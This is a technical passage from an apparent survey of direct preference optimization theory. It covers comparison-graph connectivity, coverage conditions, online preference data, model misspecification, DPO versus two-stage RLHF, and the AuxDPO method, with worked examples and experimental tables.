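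The proof that IPO's loss matches its objective assumes that both responses in a pair are drawn independently from the same distribution, which isn't the case when winners come from one model and losers from another. For the optimum to be unique, the data must cover exactly the responses that the reference policy can produce. Because the objective contains the Borda count, the target changes with the mix of responses in the data. Like DPO, IPO doesn't recover average reward for a mixed population.

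Azar and colleagues support their method, IPO, with an example of partly cyclic preferences among four responses. The fourth beats each of the others 75% of the time, while the first beats the second 99% of the time and loses to the other two. They report that IPO picks the fourth response and DPO picks the first, and they attribute DPO's choice to the 99% figure. But if all pairs are equally common and the reference is uniform, DPO's ranking follows the Borda count, which is 0.69 for the fourth response and 0.50 for the first. The exact minimizer of DPO's loss therefore also favours the fourth, so the 99% figure can't explain the difference, which probably comes from the sampling or the training run.

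Xu and colleagues maximize the same total preference as IPO, but they estimate it with their doubly robust method, whose preference model doesn't have to be Bradley-Terry.

Density-ratio methods do not model why people chose as they did. *Direct Density Ratio Optimization* (Higuchi and Suzuki, 2025) estimates the ratio between the distributions of preferred and unpreferred responses and aims to match the preferred distribution. It assumes instead that the preferred responses are a sample of what the model should produce. When people choose between two responses, the distribution of preferred responses depends on which pairs they see, so the method's target does too. The same is true of fine-tuning on the preferred responses.

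To handle ties, Chen, Yang and colleagues keep the rest of DPO and replace the Bradley-Terry formula with the Davidson or the Rao-Kupper model. Both models need an extra parameter for how often equally good responses tie, which the researchers set so that such responses tie half the time. In experiments on translation and summarization, adding near-tied pairs to ordinary DPO made the results worse at almost every distance from the reference policy. Training on the same pairs with either modified loss didn't cause that drop. But the researchers treated pairs of responses with nearly equal automatic scores as ties, so the experiments don't show which model describes people who can't decide.

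## Which comparisons are needed to determine the policy

The fourth assumption of the recovery theorem concerns which pairs of responses people compare. If no chain of comparisons connects two responses, collecting more labels on the pairs already compared can't make up for it. For example, a developer with a billion labels comparing A with B would still know nothing about C.

In every policy in the table, B's probability is 1.631 times A's, so each policy has the lowest possible loss on comparisons of A and B.

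| Policy (A, B, C) | DPO loss | Value of the penalized objective |
|---|---|---|
| 0.376, 0.614, 0.010 | 0.582 | 0.331 |
| 0.304, 0.496, 0.200 | 0.582 | 0.798 |
| 0.179, 0.292, 0.529 (π*) | 0.582 | 1.027 |
| 0.004, 0.006, 0.990 | 0.582 | 0.445 |

The first and last policies are worse than the untrained one, whose value is 0.700. If C's true reward were −10 instead of 2, the last policy would perform very badly, but its loss would still be 0.582.

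Training has to end at one of these policies, but the data do not determine which. If each response has its own parameter, gradient descent from π_ref leaves C's probability at about 0.200, because the loss does not depend on C's parameter. In a neural network the responses share parameters, so training can raise or lower C's probability.

### The comparison graph

A prompt's comparison graph has a point for each response and a line between any two responses that people compare. If the policy family is unrestricted, the population loss has a single minimizer exactly when this graph is connected, meaning that a path of lines joins every pair of responses.

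The proof of the recovery theorem covers the case where the graph is connected. If the graph has separate pieces, doubling the probability of every response in one piece and then rescaling all the probabilities to sum to 1 changes the policy without changing the loss. This is because the ratios within each piece stay the same, and every comparison lies within a piece. With k pieces, k − 1 numbers remain undetermined.

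The comparison graph can be connected without including every pair. Ten responses form 45 pairs, but nine are enough if they connect all ten responses. A dataset can leave the graph disconnected even if it includes every response. If people compare short answers only with short answers and long ones only with long ones, the labels can't determine how often the policy should give a long answer.

A graph can also be connected only through pairs that are rarely compared. Pukdee and colleagues measure how strongly a graph is connected by its connectivity degree. With an unrestricted family and three equally important responses, the degree is 3 if the three pairs are equally common, and 1.5 if half the comparisons are between A and B and half between B and C. If only 1% are between B and C and the rest between A and B, it falls to 0.045. With limited data, they prove a bound on the error in reward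 differences that is inversely proportional to the connectivity degree.

### Why text depends on generalization

For a prompt with 10^470 possible responses, a connected graph needs almost 10^470 different pairs. A standard dataset for summarizing Reddit posts has 92,900 training comparisons, spread over many prompts. Almost every possible response therefore appears in no comparison, and DPO can recover π* for text only if the constraints of the policy family determine the probabilities that the comparisons leave undetermined.

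The earlier one-parameter model, in which comparisons of A and B determined C's probability, is the simplest case of a more general family. In this family, each response y has a list of d numbers, φ(y), and its implicit reward is a weighted sum of them, w·φ(y). Comparing y with y' determines w·(φ(y) − φ(y')). If the differences φ(y) − φ(y') for the compared pairs point in enough independent directions, the comparisons determine all the reward differences, and d well-chosen pairs are enough for any number of responses.

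*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three responses, whose features are (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). People compare only the first two. The features change by the same amount from the second response to the third as from the first to the second, so the labels also determine the third reward. Suppose the rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10. (The paper prints the weights in the opposite order, which would make the third response the worst.) With a uniform reference and β = 1, the policy gives the third response a probability of 0.989, and both of the compared responses become less likely. The paper offers this as an explanation for the common observation that DPO often lowers the probabilities of winners and losers together.

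This idea was tested in a simulation with 100 responses, 16 features and 10,000 comparisons among the first 50 responses. The best response was not among those 50, but DPO still raised its probability. In a second simulation, with 500 responses and no shared features, the comparisons covered only the first 250, and the average probability of the others rose during training. Nothing in the data supported that rise, and those responses could have been arbitrarily bad.

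Filling gaps in this way requires the further assumption that the family contains π* and no other policy that agrees with π* on the compared pairs. A large language model can probably represent many policies that agree on those pairs and differ elsewhere. If so, the comparisons and the family don't determine a single policy, and the result depends on which one training reaches.

### Coverage as a ratio

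Reinforcement learning research usually measures coverage by the ratio of how often a policy produces a response to how often that response appears in the data. Let μ be the distribution that generated the responses in the data.

| Condition | Requirement | Smallest constant in the running example, with μ = π_ref |
|---|---|---|
| Global coverage | π(y\|x)/μ(y\|x) ≤ C for every policy π | 5 |
| KL-ball coverage | The same, but only for policies within a given KL divergence of π_ref | At most 5 |
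| Target coverage | π*(y\|x)/μ(y\|x) ≤ C | 2.65 |

The global constant is 1 divided by the probability of the rarest response, because one possible policy always produces that response. For text, the constant is finite but at least 10^470, which is too large to give a useful bound.

Target coverage is much easier to satisfy. If the responses come from π_ref and the rewards lie between 0 and R, the ratio never exceeds exp(R/β), although this bound can be large (about 22,000 for R = 1 and β = 0.1). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a 2021 proof that this condition determines whether learning from a fixed dataset of observed rewards can succeed. If the constant is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee an improvement on the policy that produced the data. If it is finite, a suitable algorithm can learn a nearly optimal policy from enough data, but DPO is not necessarily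 such an algorithm.

All three ratios describe single responses, so the comparison graph is still needed. The ratios imply that the comparisons link the responses if both responses in each pair are drawn independently from μ, but not if developers pair responses in some other way.

### A small error on the data and a bad policy

Song and colleagues argue that DPO needs global coverage. In their counterexample, the reference produces only two of three responses. They construct a policy by multiplying both of π*'s probabilities by exp(−s/β) for some small s and giving the remainder to the third response. Apart from the usual constant, the implicit rewards of the first two responses are wrong by only s. At β = 1 and s = 0.01, the third response has a probability of about 1%. The reference never produces it, so the KL divergence is infinite and the penalized objective is minus infinity. This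 is the first policy in the table at the start of the section, with a reference that cannot produce C.

They also prove that global coverage is sufficient when the error on the data is small. If ε is the mean squared error of the implicit reward on the data, DPO falls short of the best value by at most a multiple of C√ε. The proof bounds the shortfall by the error in the reward difference between a response from π* and one from the learned policy. The data contain pairs from π_ref instead, and the constant C accounts for the difference. Because the learned policy could be any policy, C must be large enough for every policy.

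According to Song and colleagues, KL-ball coverage is enough for two-stage RLHF because the method applies the KL penalty to responses the policy generates. If the reward model's scores lie between −R' and R', the resulting policy is within a KL divergence of 2R'/β of the reference.

Language models meet the conditions of the recovery theorem, and these rule out the infinite loss in the counterexample. A finite version can still occur, as another construction in the same paper shows. Suppose the reference policy produces a response once in 810,000 times, and the implicit reward for that response is 30 too high. The mean squared error of the implicit reward is about 0.001, and if the true rewards lie between 0 and 2, the DPO loss is within 0.0001 of its minimum. At β = 1, however, the policy produces this response almost every time, because the error multiplies its odds by e^30, or about 10^13.

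The contrast with RLHF is weakened by its dependence on a limit on the reward model's scores. Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF fails in the same way without this limit, and justify the limit by noting that developers routinely clip or normalize rewards. Even with the limit, the KL ball can be large. For R' = 1 and β = 0.1 its radius is 20, so it can include a policy that always gives an answer the reference policy produces about once in 485 million tries.

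The result establishes that some bad policy has a small error on the data, but not that training finds it. Gopalan and colleagues object that global coverage isn't sufficient if the policy family lacks π*. This is compatible with Song and colleagues' result, which assumes a small error on the data, because such a family may be unable to reach that error.

### Connectivity in real datasets

Pukdee and colleagues measured connectivity on four public preference datasets. For each dataset, they fitted a linear reward model to the internal representations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 10,000 comparisons. They tested all four models on the same comparisons from UltraFeedback, a general-purpose dataset, labeled by a stronger reward model. Connectivity here measures how well the training pairs determine reward differences on the test set, and the margin is the typical size of the learned differences.

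| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF emphasize safety, so they may cover everyday requests poorly. SHP has smaller margins but better connectivity, and it led to higher accuracy than either. However, HH-RLHF has almost four times the connectivity of PKU-SafeRLHF but did not lead to higher accuracy. Four datasets are too few to separate the effect of connectivity from the effects of other differences between them.

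A simulation with a known reward gives clearer evidence. Pukdee and colleagues chose the losing responses to maximize connectivity, which improved accuracy only when the reward differences were large. When the differences were small, the labels were too noisy for better-chosen pairs to help.

### Collecting comparisons from the current policy

One way to fill gaps in the comparisons is to collect new ones during training, using responses from the current policy. Suppose the reference produces an excellent response with probability 0.001, and its reward is 5 higher than that of any other response. At β = 1, π* produces it with probability 0.129. It would be paired with a different response in about 1 comparison in 500 if both responses were sampled from π_ref, but in more than 1 in 5 if both were sampled from π*.

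Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, analyse this effect for policies built on features, as in the earlier example. In each round, the method they study draws pairs from the current policy, obtains labels and minimizes the DPO loss again. If the first batch is large enough, the new policy is closer to π*, so the next batch covers π* better. They prove that poor initial coverage multiplies the amount of data needed by any method that uses only pairs from the starting policy. When pairs are collected repeatedly, poor initial coverage matters mainly at the start.

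The reference policy in the loss must stay fixed. If each round of training uses the previous round's policy as its reference, the reward accumulates, and after K rounds the policy is optimal for a penalty of β/K instead of β. In the running example with β = 1, C has a probability of 0.801 after two rounds and more than 0.999 after ten.

Sampling new pairs is a slow way to find a response that the starting policy almost never produces. Kim and colleagues therefore propose drawing half of the data from a fixed distribution, designed in advance to compare responses along every feature direction. With this data, two rounds are enough, whatever the initial coverage. But designing the distribution requires known features and a separate calculation for every prompt, which would be difficult for text.

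In one experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, three rounds of fresh pairs raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 32.0% to 45.4%, while three passes over a fixed dataset raised it to 41.3%. A reward model labeled the pairs, since people can't label responses at this scale during training. The policy therefore converges to the reward model's preferences, including its mistakes.

Fresh pairs, sampled from the model itself, are not always better than fixed pairs. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, trained three models for two rounds each, using either fixed pairs from UltraFeedback or fresh pairs, both labelled by an automatic preference model. The table gives the change in AlpacaEval 2 win rate, in percentage points, from each starting point.

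| Model and starting point | Starting win rate | Fixed pairs | Model's own pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, before DPO | 24.6% | +3.1 | +9.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, after fixed pairs | 27.7% | +0.1 | +12.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, after its own pairs | 34.0% | +2.3 | +10.5 |
| Zephyr-7B, before DPO | 8.1% | +12.7 | +5.6 |
| Zephyr-7B, after fixed pairs | 20.8% | +3.0 | +12.5 |
| Zephyr-7B, after its own pairs | 13.7% | +8.5 | +5.5 |
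| Phi-2, before DPO | 5.8% | +0.2 | −1.6 |
| Phi-2, after fixed pairs | 6.0% | +0.5 | −1.1 |
| Phi-2, after its own pairs | 4.2% | +1.5 | +1.3 |

The changes for Phi-2 are too small to mean much, but Zephyr gained most from the fixed pairs at first and then from its own pairs. Sun and colleagues suggest that a weak model needs varied responses, while a stronger one needs good ones. To test this, they trained Zephyr on pairs from Llama-3, which were better than the UltraFeedback pairs but less varied. At the start, the Llama-3 pairs added only 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for the fixed pairs. After one round of training on the fixed pairs, the Llama-3 pairs added 8.6 points, while a second round on the fixed pairs added 3.0.

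This fits the theory of coverage. A weak model rarely produces the responses that π* favours, so its own pairs contain little information about them, while the UltraFeedback responses come from many models. But the experiment measured win rates, not coverage, so it can't confirm this explanation.

Coverage can also get worse during training. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) constructs a case where training on rewards fails even with exact gradients and good initial coverage. This result applies to policy-gradient methods, a form of reinforcement learning, and not to DPO.

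### Methods that need less coverage

Another approach keeps the fixed dataset and restrains the policy where the comparisons provide no information. Song and colleagues add a KL penalty to the DPO loss and estimate it from unlabeled responses that the model generates during training. If people compare only A and B, a very small penalty selects the policy (0.296, 0.483, 0.220), the closest to the reference among those that fit the data. This keeps C near its original probability but can't recover the correct value of 0.529. If the comparisons already link all the responses, the extra penalty pulls the policy away from π*.

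With a 2.8-billion-parameter model on the Reddit task, their method won 50.5% of comparisons, while DPO won 44.4%. Their method also reduced the KL divergence from the reference model from 69 to 49. In a separate experiment on general chat, one pass over the data took 18 hours instead of 3. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* avoids generating responses and replaces the KL penalty with a term that keeps the reference model's original training data probable.

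In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) aim for a guarantee that depends only on target coverage. Two earlier DPO variants, χ²PO and DPO+SFT, have such guarantees but require the developer to know, at least approximately, which distribution produced the responses. Developers often don't know this, since public datasets include responses from proprietary models.

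The new method, PEPO, splits the comparisons into several parts and trains a separate lightweight version of the model on each. It adjusts for the arbitrary constant in each version's rewards, takes the lowest probability that any version gives each response, and rescales the results to sum to one. If one version gives a response a probability of 0.6 and another gives it 0.05, the combined policy starts from 0.05. This lowers the probability of responses that look good in only part of the data.

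Barla and colleagues measure target coverage by the sum of π*(y|x)²/μ(y|x) over all responses, averaged over prompts. In the running example this is 1.75, compared with 5 for the worst possible policy. Their bound uses only the smaller number. It also holds with any other policy in place of π*, so given enough data, PEPO is guaranteed to do nearly as well as any policy the data cover well. If the data never contain a response that π* uses, the coverage constant for π* is infinite and the bound doesn't guarantee that PEPO approaches π*'s performance.

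The proof applies only when each response has its own parameter, and the bound grows with the square of the number of responses, so the result has no practical use for text. The proof also requires many versions of the model. For 1,000 prompts with 1,000 responses each and 95% confidence, the formula gives 84 versions, while the experiments used two or three.

PEPO nevertheless performed well in experiments. On UltraFeedback, it beat the initial Llama model in 76.1% of comparisons, against 70.7% for χ²PO and 69.7% for DPO+SFT. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%. Ordinary DPO improved for a few passes over the data and then got worse, while PEPO's win rate levelled off. Barla and colleagues leave open whether a DPO-like method can have the same guarantee for general policy families without knowing where the responses came from.

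## When the model family does not contain the optimal policy

PEPO's guarantee, like several before it, assumes that every response has its own parameter. Real models have far fewer parameters, so π* may lie outside the policy family. The recovery theorem's third assumption, realizability, then fails, and neither more data nor better training can produce π*. A larger family would solve this problem, but it would not help if people's preferences didn't fit the Bradley-Terry model. Without a larger family, DPO can return a policy much worse than the best one available.

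### What a table can represent and a network cannot

A tabular policy has one free parameter θ(x,y) for each prompt and response, and its probabilities are proportional to π_ref(y|x) exp(θ(x,y)). Setting every θ(x,y) to r*(x,y)/β gives π*, so the tabular family contains the regularized optimum for any reward. A smaller family contains it only for some rewards.

In the feature-based models described earlier, a response's implicit reward is a weighted sum of its features plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The implicit reward of π* equals the true reward r* up to such a constant, so the family contains π* exactly when r* is also a weighted sum of the features plus a constant for each prompt.

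In a neural network the features also depend on the parameters, so no such simple test exists. But counting parameters shows that a network cannot contain π* for every reward. Llama 3.1 8B has about 8 billion parameters. With its vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, a table of probabilities for every 100-token response to a single prompt would have about 10^511 entries. The network may still contain π* for the reward people actually have, if that reward has a structure the network can represent.

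The output layer imposes a more specific limit. At each position in a text, a language model computes a hidden state of D numbers, and a linear layer converts it into a score for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, explain that a matrix of these scores for many contexts has rank at most D. In the largest model they trained, D was 4,096 and V was 49,152, so the model can't choose its next-token probabilities freely in every context. If DPO leaves this model's output layer unchanged, it can shift the scores at each position in only 4,096 independent directions.

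Godey and Artzi prove that, despite this limit, a model with D of at least 2 can give the most likely next token a probability arbitrarily close to the correct one. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) tests how much the limit matters by finding the best rank-D approximation to next-token frequencies counted in training data. The paper describes a low-rank structure in its sample but does not establish whether this structure would persist with more contexts.

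### Why π* can be harder to represent than the reward

A reward model reads a complete response and returns one number. A language model has to choose the first token before the rest of the response exists, so it needs to account for everything that could follow. Shi and colleagues write the optimal policy token by token as

π*(next token | text so far) ∝ π_ref(next token | text so far) × exp(q*/β),

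where q* is the value of choosing that token. For the last token of a response, q* is the response's reward. For an earlier token, it is β times the logarithm of the average of exp(r*/β) over all the ways the reference policy might finish the response.

In the running example, suppose response A starts with the token u, and B and C both start with v. The reference probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so after v the reference policy generates B 60% of the time and C 40%. At β = 1 the value of u is 0, and the value of v is log(0.6e + 0.4e²) = 1.523. Under the optimal policy, the first token is therefore v with probability 0.821, the sum of the policy's probabilities for B and C.

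If the reference wrote B 90% of the time after v, the value of v would fall to 1.159. If β were 0.5 instead of 1, the value would rise to 1.634. The rewards are 0, 1 and 2 in all three cases, so a reward model would have to learn the same function each time, but the policy would have to learn a different one.

Shi and colleagues conclude that a policy is more likely to be misspecified than a reward model of the same size. They suggest this is why developers can get acceptable results from a small reward model, such as one with 6 billion parameters for a policy with 175 billion. Their argument is plausible, but it is not a proof about real networks. The policy starts as a copy of π_ref, so it may already hold much of the information about how responses are likely to continue.

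*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) gives an extreme version of the contrast for imitation learning, in which a policy learns from an expert's demonstrations. It constructs a set of experts whose value functions all fit in a single two-dimensional class, while any policy class that contains every expert must be exponentially large. This is a worst case and does not concern DPO, but it shows that functions describing how good actions are can be far simpler than the policies.

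### Three responses and one parameter

Gopalan and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example small enough to solve by hand. A prompt has three responses, F, G and H, with true rewards 1, 2 and 0, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one third. The model has a single parameter θ, and its probabilities for F, G and H are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so making G more likely always makes F less likely relative to H. At β = 1, π* gives the three responses probabilities of 0.245, 0.665 and 0.090, and no value of θ produces these.

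The implicit rewards of F, G and H are θ, −θ and 0, up to a constant. If people compare only F with H, the log-odds of preferring F are 1, so DPO sets θ = 1. This fits the labels perfectly but reduces the probability of G, the best response, from 0.333 to 0.090. If people compare only F with G, the log-odds of preferring G are 1, so −2θ = 1 and θ = −0.5.

The table shows the result for several mixes of comparisons, assuming unlimited labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The last column gives the penalized objective at β = 1.

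| Comparisons | θ | Probabilities of F, G, H | Mean reward | Penalized value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (π_ref) | 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| F–H only | 1 | 0.665, 0.090, 0.245 | 0.845 | 0.579 |
| 50 F–H, 5 F–G, 5 G–H | 0.40 | 0.472, 0.212, 0.316 | 0.896 | 0.844 |
| Equal numbers | −0.43 | 0.205, 0.481, 0.314 | 1.167 | 1.109 |
| F–G only | −0.5 | 0.186, 0.506, 0.307 | 1.199 | 1.121 |
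| G–H only | −2 | 0.016, 0.867, 0.117 | 1.750 | 1.092 |
| Best in the family | −0.995 | 0.091, 0.664, 0.245 | 1.418 | 1.154 |
| π* (outside the family) | – | 0.245, 0.665, 0.090 | 1.575 | 1.309 |

In the third row, the trained policy has a lower mean reward than the untrained one. Missing comparisons and poor coverage can't explain this, because all three pairs occur and the reference policy produces every response often. If the family contained π*, the frequencies of the pairs would have no effect. Here the pairs pull θ towards 1, −0.5 and −2, so its final value depends on how often each pair occurs.

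Two-stage RLHF with an accurate reward model can't lower the mean reward in this way. Its second stage returns the policy in the family with the highest penalized value, which is at least the penalized value of π_ref. Because π_ref has zero KL penalty, its penalized value equals its mean reward. The penalty can only subtract from a policy's mean reward, so the returned policy's mean reward is at least as high as the reference's.

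A family that is too small doesn't always do this much damage. In the running example, the restricted model that cannot distinguish A from B can reach a penalized value of at most 0.971. With equal numbers of each pair, DPO gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.307, 0.184 and 0.509, for a value of 0.966, only about 0.005 below that maximum.

### Two ways to project onto a family

Gopalan and colleagues describe the problem geometrically. A reward function is a point in a space with one dimension for each prompt and response, and the implicit rewards of a policy family form a lower-dimensional surface in that space. If the true reward is off the surface, DPO returns the point on the surface whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs. This follows from the KL decomposition of the loss.

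The best policy in the family comes from a different projection. When β is large, the policy stays near the reference, and finding the best one reduces to a least-squares regression of the true reward on the directions in which the parameters can change the log-probabilities, with each response weighted by its reference probability. For F, G and H, the only direction is (1, −1, 0). Regressing the rewards 1, 2 and 0 on it gives a slope of −0.5, so the best θ is about −1/(2β). At β = 10 this gives −0.050, and the exact optimum is about −0.053. At β = 1 the policy moves too far from the reference for the approximation to be accurate. The formula gives −0.5, but the optimum is −0.995.

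The two projections nearly agree when people compare pairs drawn independently from π_ref and the differences in reward are small. The DPO loss is then approximately a squared error in reward differences, averaged over those pairs, so minimizing it is approximately the same regression. With a uniform reference, independent draws give equal numbers of the three pairs, and DPO's answer of −0.43/β is fairly close to −0.5/β. They still differ because the logistic curve flattens, but the difference nearly vanishes if the rewards are scaled down to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.

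The sharp drop in reward therefore requires a mix of pairs that is far from what the reference policy would produce. Gopalan and colleagues assume that both responses come from π_ref, but such sampling would be very unlikely to produce their fixed counts of 5, 5 and 50. Public preference datasets often contain pairs from other sources, however, so developers can't rule the case out.

### Which method does better

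Shi and colleagues compare DPO with two-stage RLHF when each model family is large enough and when it is not. They assume unlimited data and perfect optimization, and judge each policy by its penalized value under the true reward.

| Reward family contains r* | Policy family contains π* | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both methods return π* |
| Yes | No | RLHF returns the best policy in the family, and DPO may return a worse one |
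| No | Yes | DPO returns π*, and RLHF may return a worse policy |
| No | No | Equal if the two families match, otherwise either can be better |

The recovery theorem covers the first row, and the example of a reward model that cannot separate a bad response from two good ones covers the third.

For the second row, Shi and colleagues apply the same limitation to the policy instead of the reward model. Suppose that K and L are equally good and M is worse. The policy's probabilities for K, L and M are proportional to e^(x/2), e^(−x/2) and 1, with x between −4 and 4, and the reference policy is uniform. If each pair is compared equally often, comparisons of K with M push x up, comparisons of L with M push it down by the same amount, and comparisons of K with L pull it towards zero. DPO therefore chooses the uniform policy, however bad M is. With rewards of 12, 12 and 0 and β = 1, that policy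 has a value of 8. The best policies in the family, at x = 4 and x = −4, have a value of about 9.93, because strongly favouring either good response makes M rare.

Shi and colleagues find numerically that DPO does not close this gap even when it collects new comparisons from the current policy as it trains and chooses the pairs with PILAF, a rule that brings the DPO loss as close as possible to the penalized objective. PILAF works when the errors in the implicit reward differences are small. In this example they cannot be small, because the true reward difference between K and M is 12 and the model's can be at most 2.

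The difficulty is that preference labels can't fully reflect a large reward gap. If x rises slightly above zero, the policy produces K more often, so K–M comparisons outnumber L–M comparisons and push x up further. But people can choose K over M at most 100% of the time, and the model already predicts 50%, so this push is limited no matter how bad M is. Near zero, the K–L comparisons pull x back twice as hard. The penalized objective contains the full reward gap of 12, so its upward push is stronger than the pull back.

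RLHF's advantage here depends on the assumption that its second stage finds the true maximum. By symmetry, the penalized objective is also flat at x = 0, so reinforcement learning with exact gradients would not move from the uniform policy either.

### When the two families match

If neither the policy family nor the reward family is large enough, the comparison between RLHF and DPO depends on how the two families relate. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that RLHF and DPO give the same policy when the reward family consists of exactly the rewards that the policies imply. They prove this first without a reference policy, and then with one, assuming in the second case that the policies with the highest likelihood overall belong to the policy family.

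Shi and colleagues remove that assumption by building the reference policy into the matching reward family, defining each reward as β log(π_θ/π_ref). Both methods then fit the same set of reward functions to the same labels, so RLHF's reward model is the implicit reward of DPO's policy. DPO's policy is the one that maximizes the penalized objective for this reward, so RLHF's second stage returns the same policy, whether or not that policy is good.

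In the example with F, G and H, RLHF would give the same low-reward policy as DPO from the same comparisons if its reward model could produce only the scores θ, −θ and 0. So RLHF's advantage in the second row of the table comes entirely from a reward model that can represent more than the policy can.

In practice, the families don't match exactly even when developers use the same architecture for both. Swamy and colleagues point out that a typical reward model replaces the layer that predicts tokens with one that outputs a single score for the whole text, whereas DPO's implicit reward is a sum of terms for individual tokens. They argue that many tasks have a generation-verification gap, meaning it is easier to recognize a good answer than to produce one. On those tasks, a reward model has a simpler function to learn than a policy does. This may matter even when both families are large enough,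 because a simpler function can need less data.

When the families match, online DPO can do better than both DPO and RLHF trained on a fixed set of pairs. Shi and colleagues assign rewards of 24, 12 and 0 to K, L and M in the same one-parameter family. With a fixed, equal mix of pairs, DPO and RLHF both settle at x ≈ 1.51, with a value of 15.6. With pairs sampled from the current policy, L becomes rarer, and so do the L–M comparisons that held x down. As a result, x rises to its limit of 4, where the value is 20.3.

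If one family is strictly larger than the other but neither is large enough, Shi and colleagues construct examples where RLHF does better and others where DPO does. Some are quite artificial. In one, the reward family contains a single function, which wrongly ranks one of two equally good responses above the other. RLHF beats DPO by 0.729 to 0.667 because this mistake happens to push probability away from the bad response. In another, a richer reward model overestimates the reward gap and makes RLHF worse than DPO, but the difference in value is only about 0.000005. These examples prove that no general ranking exists, but they give little indication of how large a difference a developer should expect.

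### Experiments with frozen layers

Shi and colleagues also tested these cases, using the setup from their comparison of DPO and RLHF at different reward scales. GPT-2-large is the policy, and a harmlessness model's scores serve as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers. They weakened the reward model by freezing everything except its last block and output layer and training it on preference labels. In the strong-reward condition, RLHF used the true scores directly.

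| Policy | Reward model | Better method |
|---|---|---|
| Half frozen | True scores | RLHF |
| Fully trained | Mostly frozen | DPO |
| Half frozen | Mostly frozen | DPO |

The results matched the theory's predictions over three random seeds. Shi and colleagues attribute the result in the last row to a reward model that was even more limited than the policy.

The experiments are less direct evidence than the theory. The DPO runs were online, with labels computed from the true scores, so they don't test DPO on a fixed dataset. Nobody can check whether the model family contained π* when all layers were trained, or whether freezing half of them excluded it. RLHF also outperformed online DPO with nothing frozen when the rewards were large, so some of its lead in the first row could have another cause.

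Shi and colleagues also cite larger studies in support, including the original DPO experiment on film reviews. They attribute DPO's win over reinforcement learning in that experiment to a weak reward model. But DPO also beat reinforcement learning trained on the classifier's true scores, a result that a weak reward model can't explain.

### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, a modified loss intended to find the best policy in the family without a separate reward model. It adds an auxiliary number δ(x,y) to the implicit reward of every response. The developer trains these numbers together with θ, then discards them.

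Without a restriction, the auxiliary numbers could explain all the labels by themselves and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore requires that

E[δ(x,y) ∇log π_ref(y|x)] = 0,

where the average is over prompts and responses from the reference policy, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters, evaluated at the reference. Mathematically, δ must lie in the null space of a matrix whose columns are these gradients, each weighted by how often the response occurs. In effect, δ can absorb only the part of the reward that is uncorrelated with every small change the policy could make.

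For F, G and H, the gradients are 1, −1 and 0, so the constraint requires δ to be the same for F and G, and leaves H free. At β = 1 the true rewards split into

(1, 2, 0) = (−0.5, 0.5, 0) + (1.5, 1.5, 0).

The first part is the implicit reward for θ = −0.5, and the second part is δ. Their sum fits every comparison perfectly, so it no longer matters how often each pair is compared. Gopalan and colleagues simulated 50 F–H comparisons and 5 of each other pair, and found that DPO lowered the mean reward to 0.895 while AuxDPO raised it to 1.199. With equal numbers of pairs, AuxDPO gave the same answer as before. The comparisons still have to link all the responses. If people compared only F with H, any value of θ would fit, because δ could make up the difference.

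Gopalan and colleagues prove that, for any tolerance, if β is large enough, the minimizer of the AuxDPO loss is the best θ in the family up to an error of the order of that tolerance. This guarantee is weak on its own, because the best θ moves towards the reference as β grows, and eventually the untrained model would satisfy it too. Their proof supports the more useful conclusion that the error in the implicit reward is small. That error doesn't shrink merely because the policy stays close to the reference.

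At β = 1, the guarantee does not cover this example. AuxDPO's θ of −0.5 has a penalized value of 1.121, slightly above the 1.109 that DPO achieves with equal numbers of pairs but below the family's best of 1.154. In this example, AuxDPO mainly protects against a bad mix of pairs.

### From the constraint to a language model

For a language model, the constraint covers every possible response, so it can't be computed exactly. Gopalan and colleagues keep one auxiliary number for each response in the dataset and replace the constraint with a penalty, which they calculate on small batches.

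The theory relies on having far more responses than parameters, which makes the null space large, but a batch has far fewer responses than parameters. Each response has a gradient with 8 billion entries, and a few dozen such gradients will almost certainly be linearly independent. In that case, only δ = 0 satisfies the batch constraint exactly, and AuxDPO reduces to ordinary DPO. Gopalan and colleagues recognize this danger and add a small term that rewards nonzero values of δ, together with a cap on their size. The trained δ is therefore a compromise between the penalty, the cap and the labels, and the guarantee doesn't cover it. When only a small number of parameters are trainable, Gopalan and colleagues can enforce the constraint exactly over the whole dataset.

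They tested the method with Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 exam questions with ten possible answers each. In one setting they trained on UltraFeedback, and in the other they trained on 80% of the MMLU-Pro questions and tested on the rest. DPOP is a variant of DPO that adds a penalty to keep the winning response's probability from falling. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

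| Method | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 25.37 | 25.37 |
| DPO | 27.06 | 46.60 |
| IPO | 31.73 | 47.17 |
| DPOP | 32.64 | 48.25 |
| AuxDPO | 39.26 | 51.95 |

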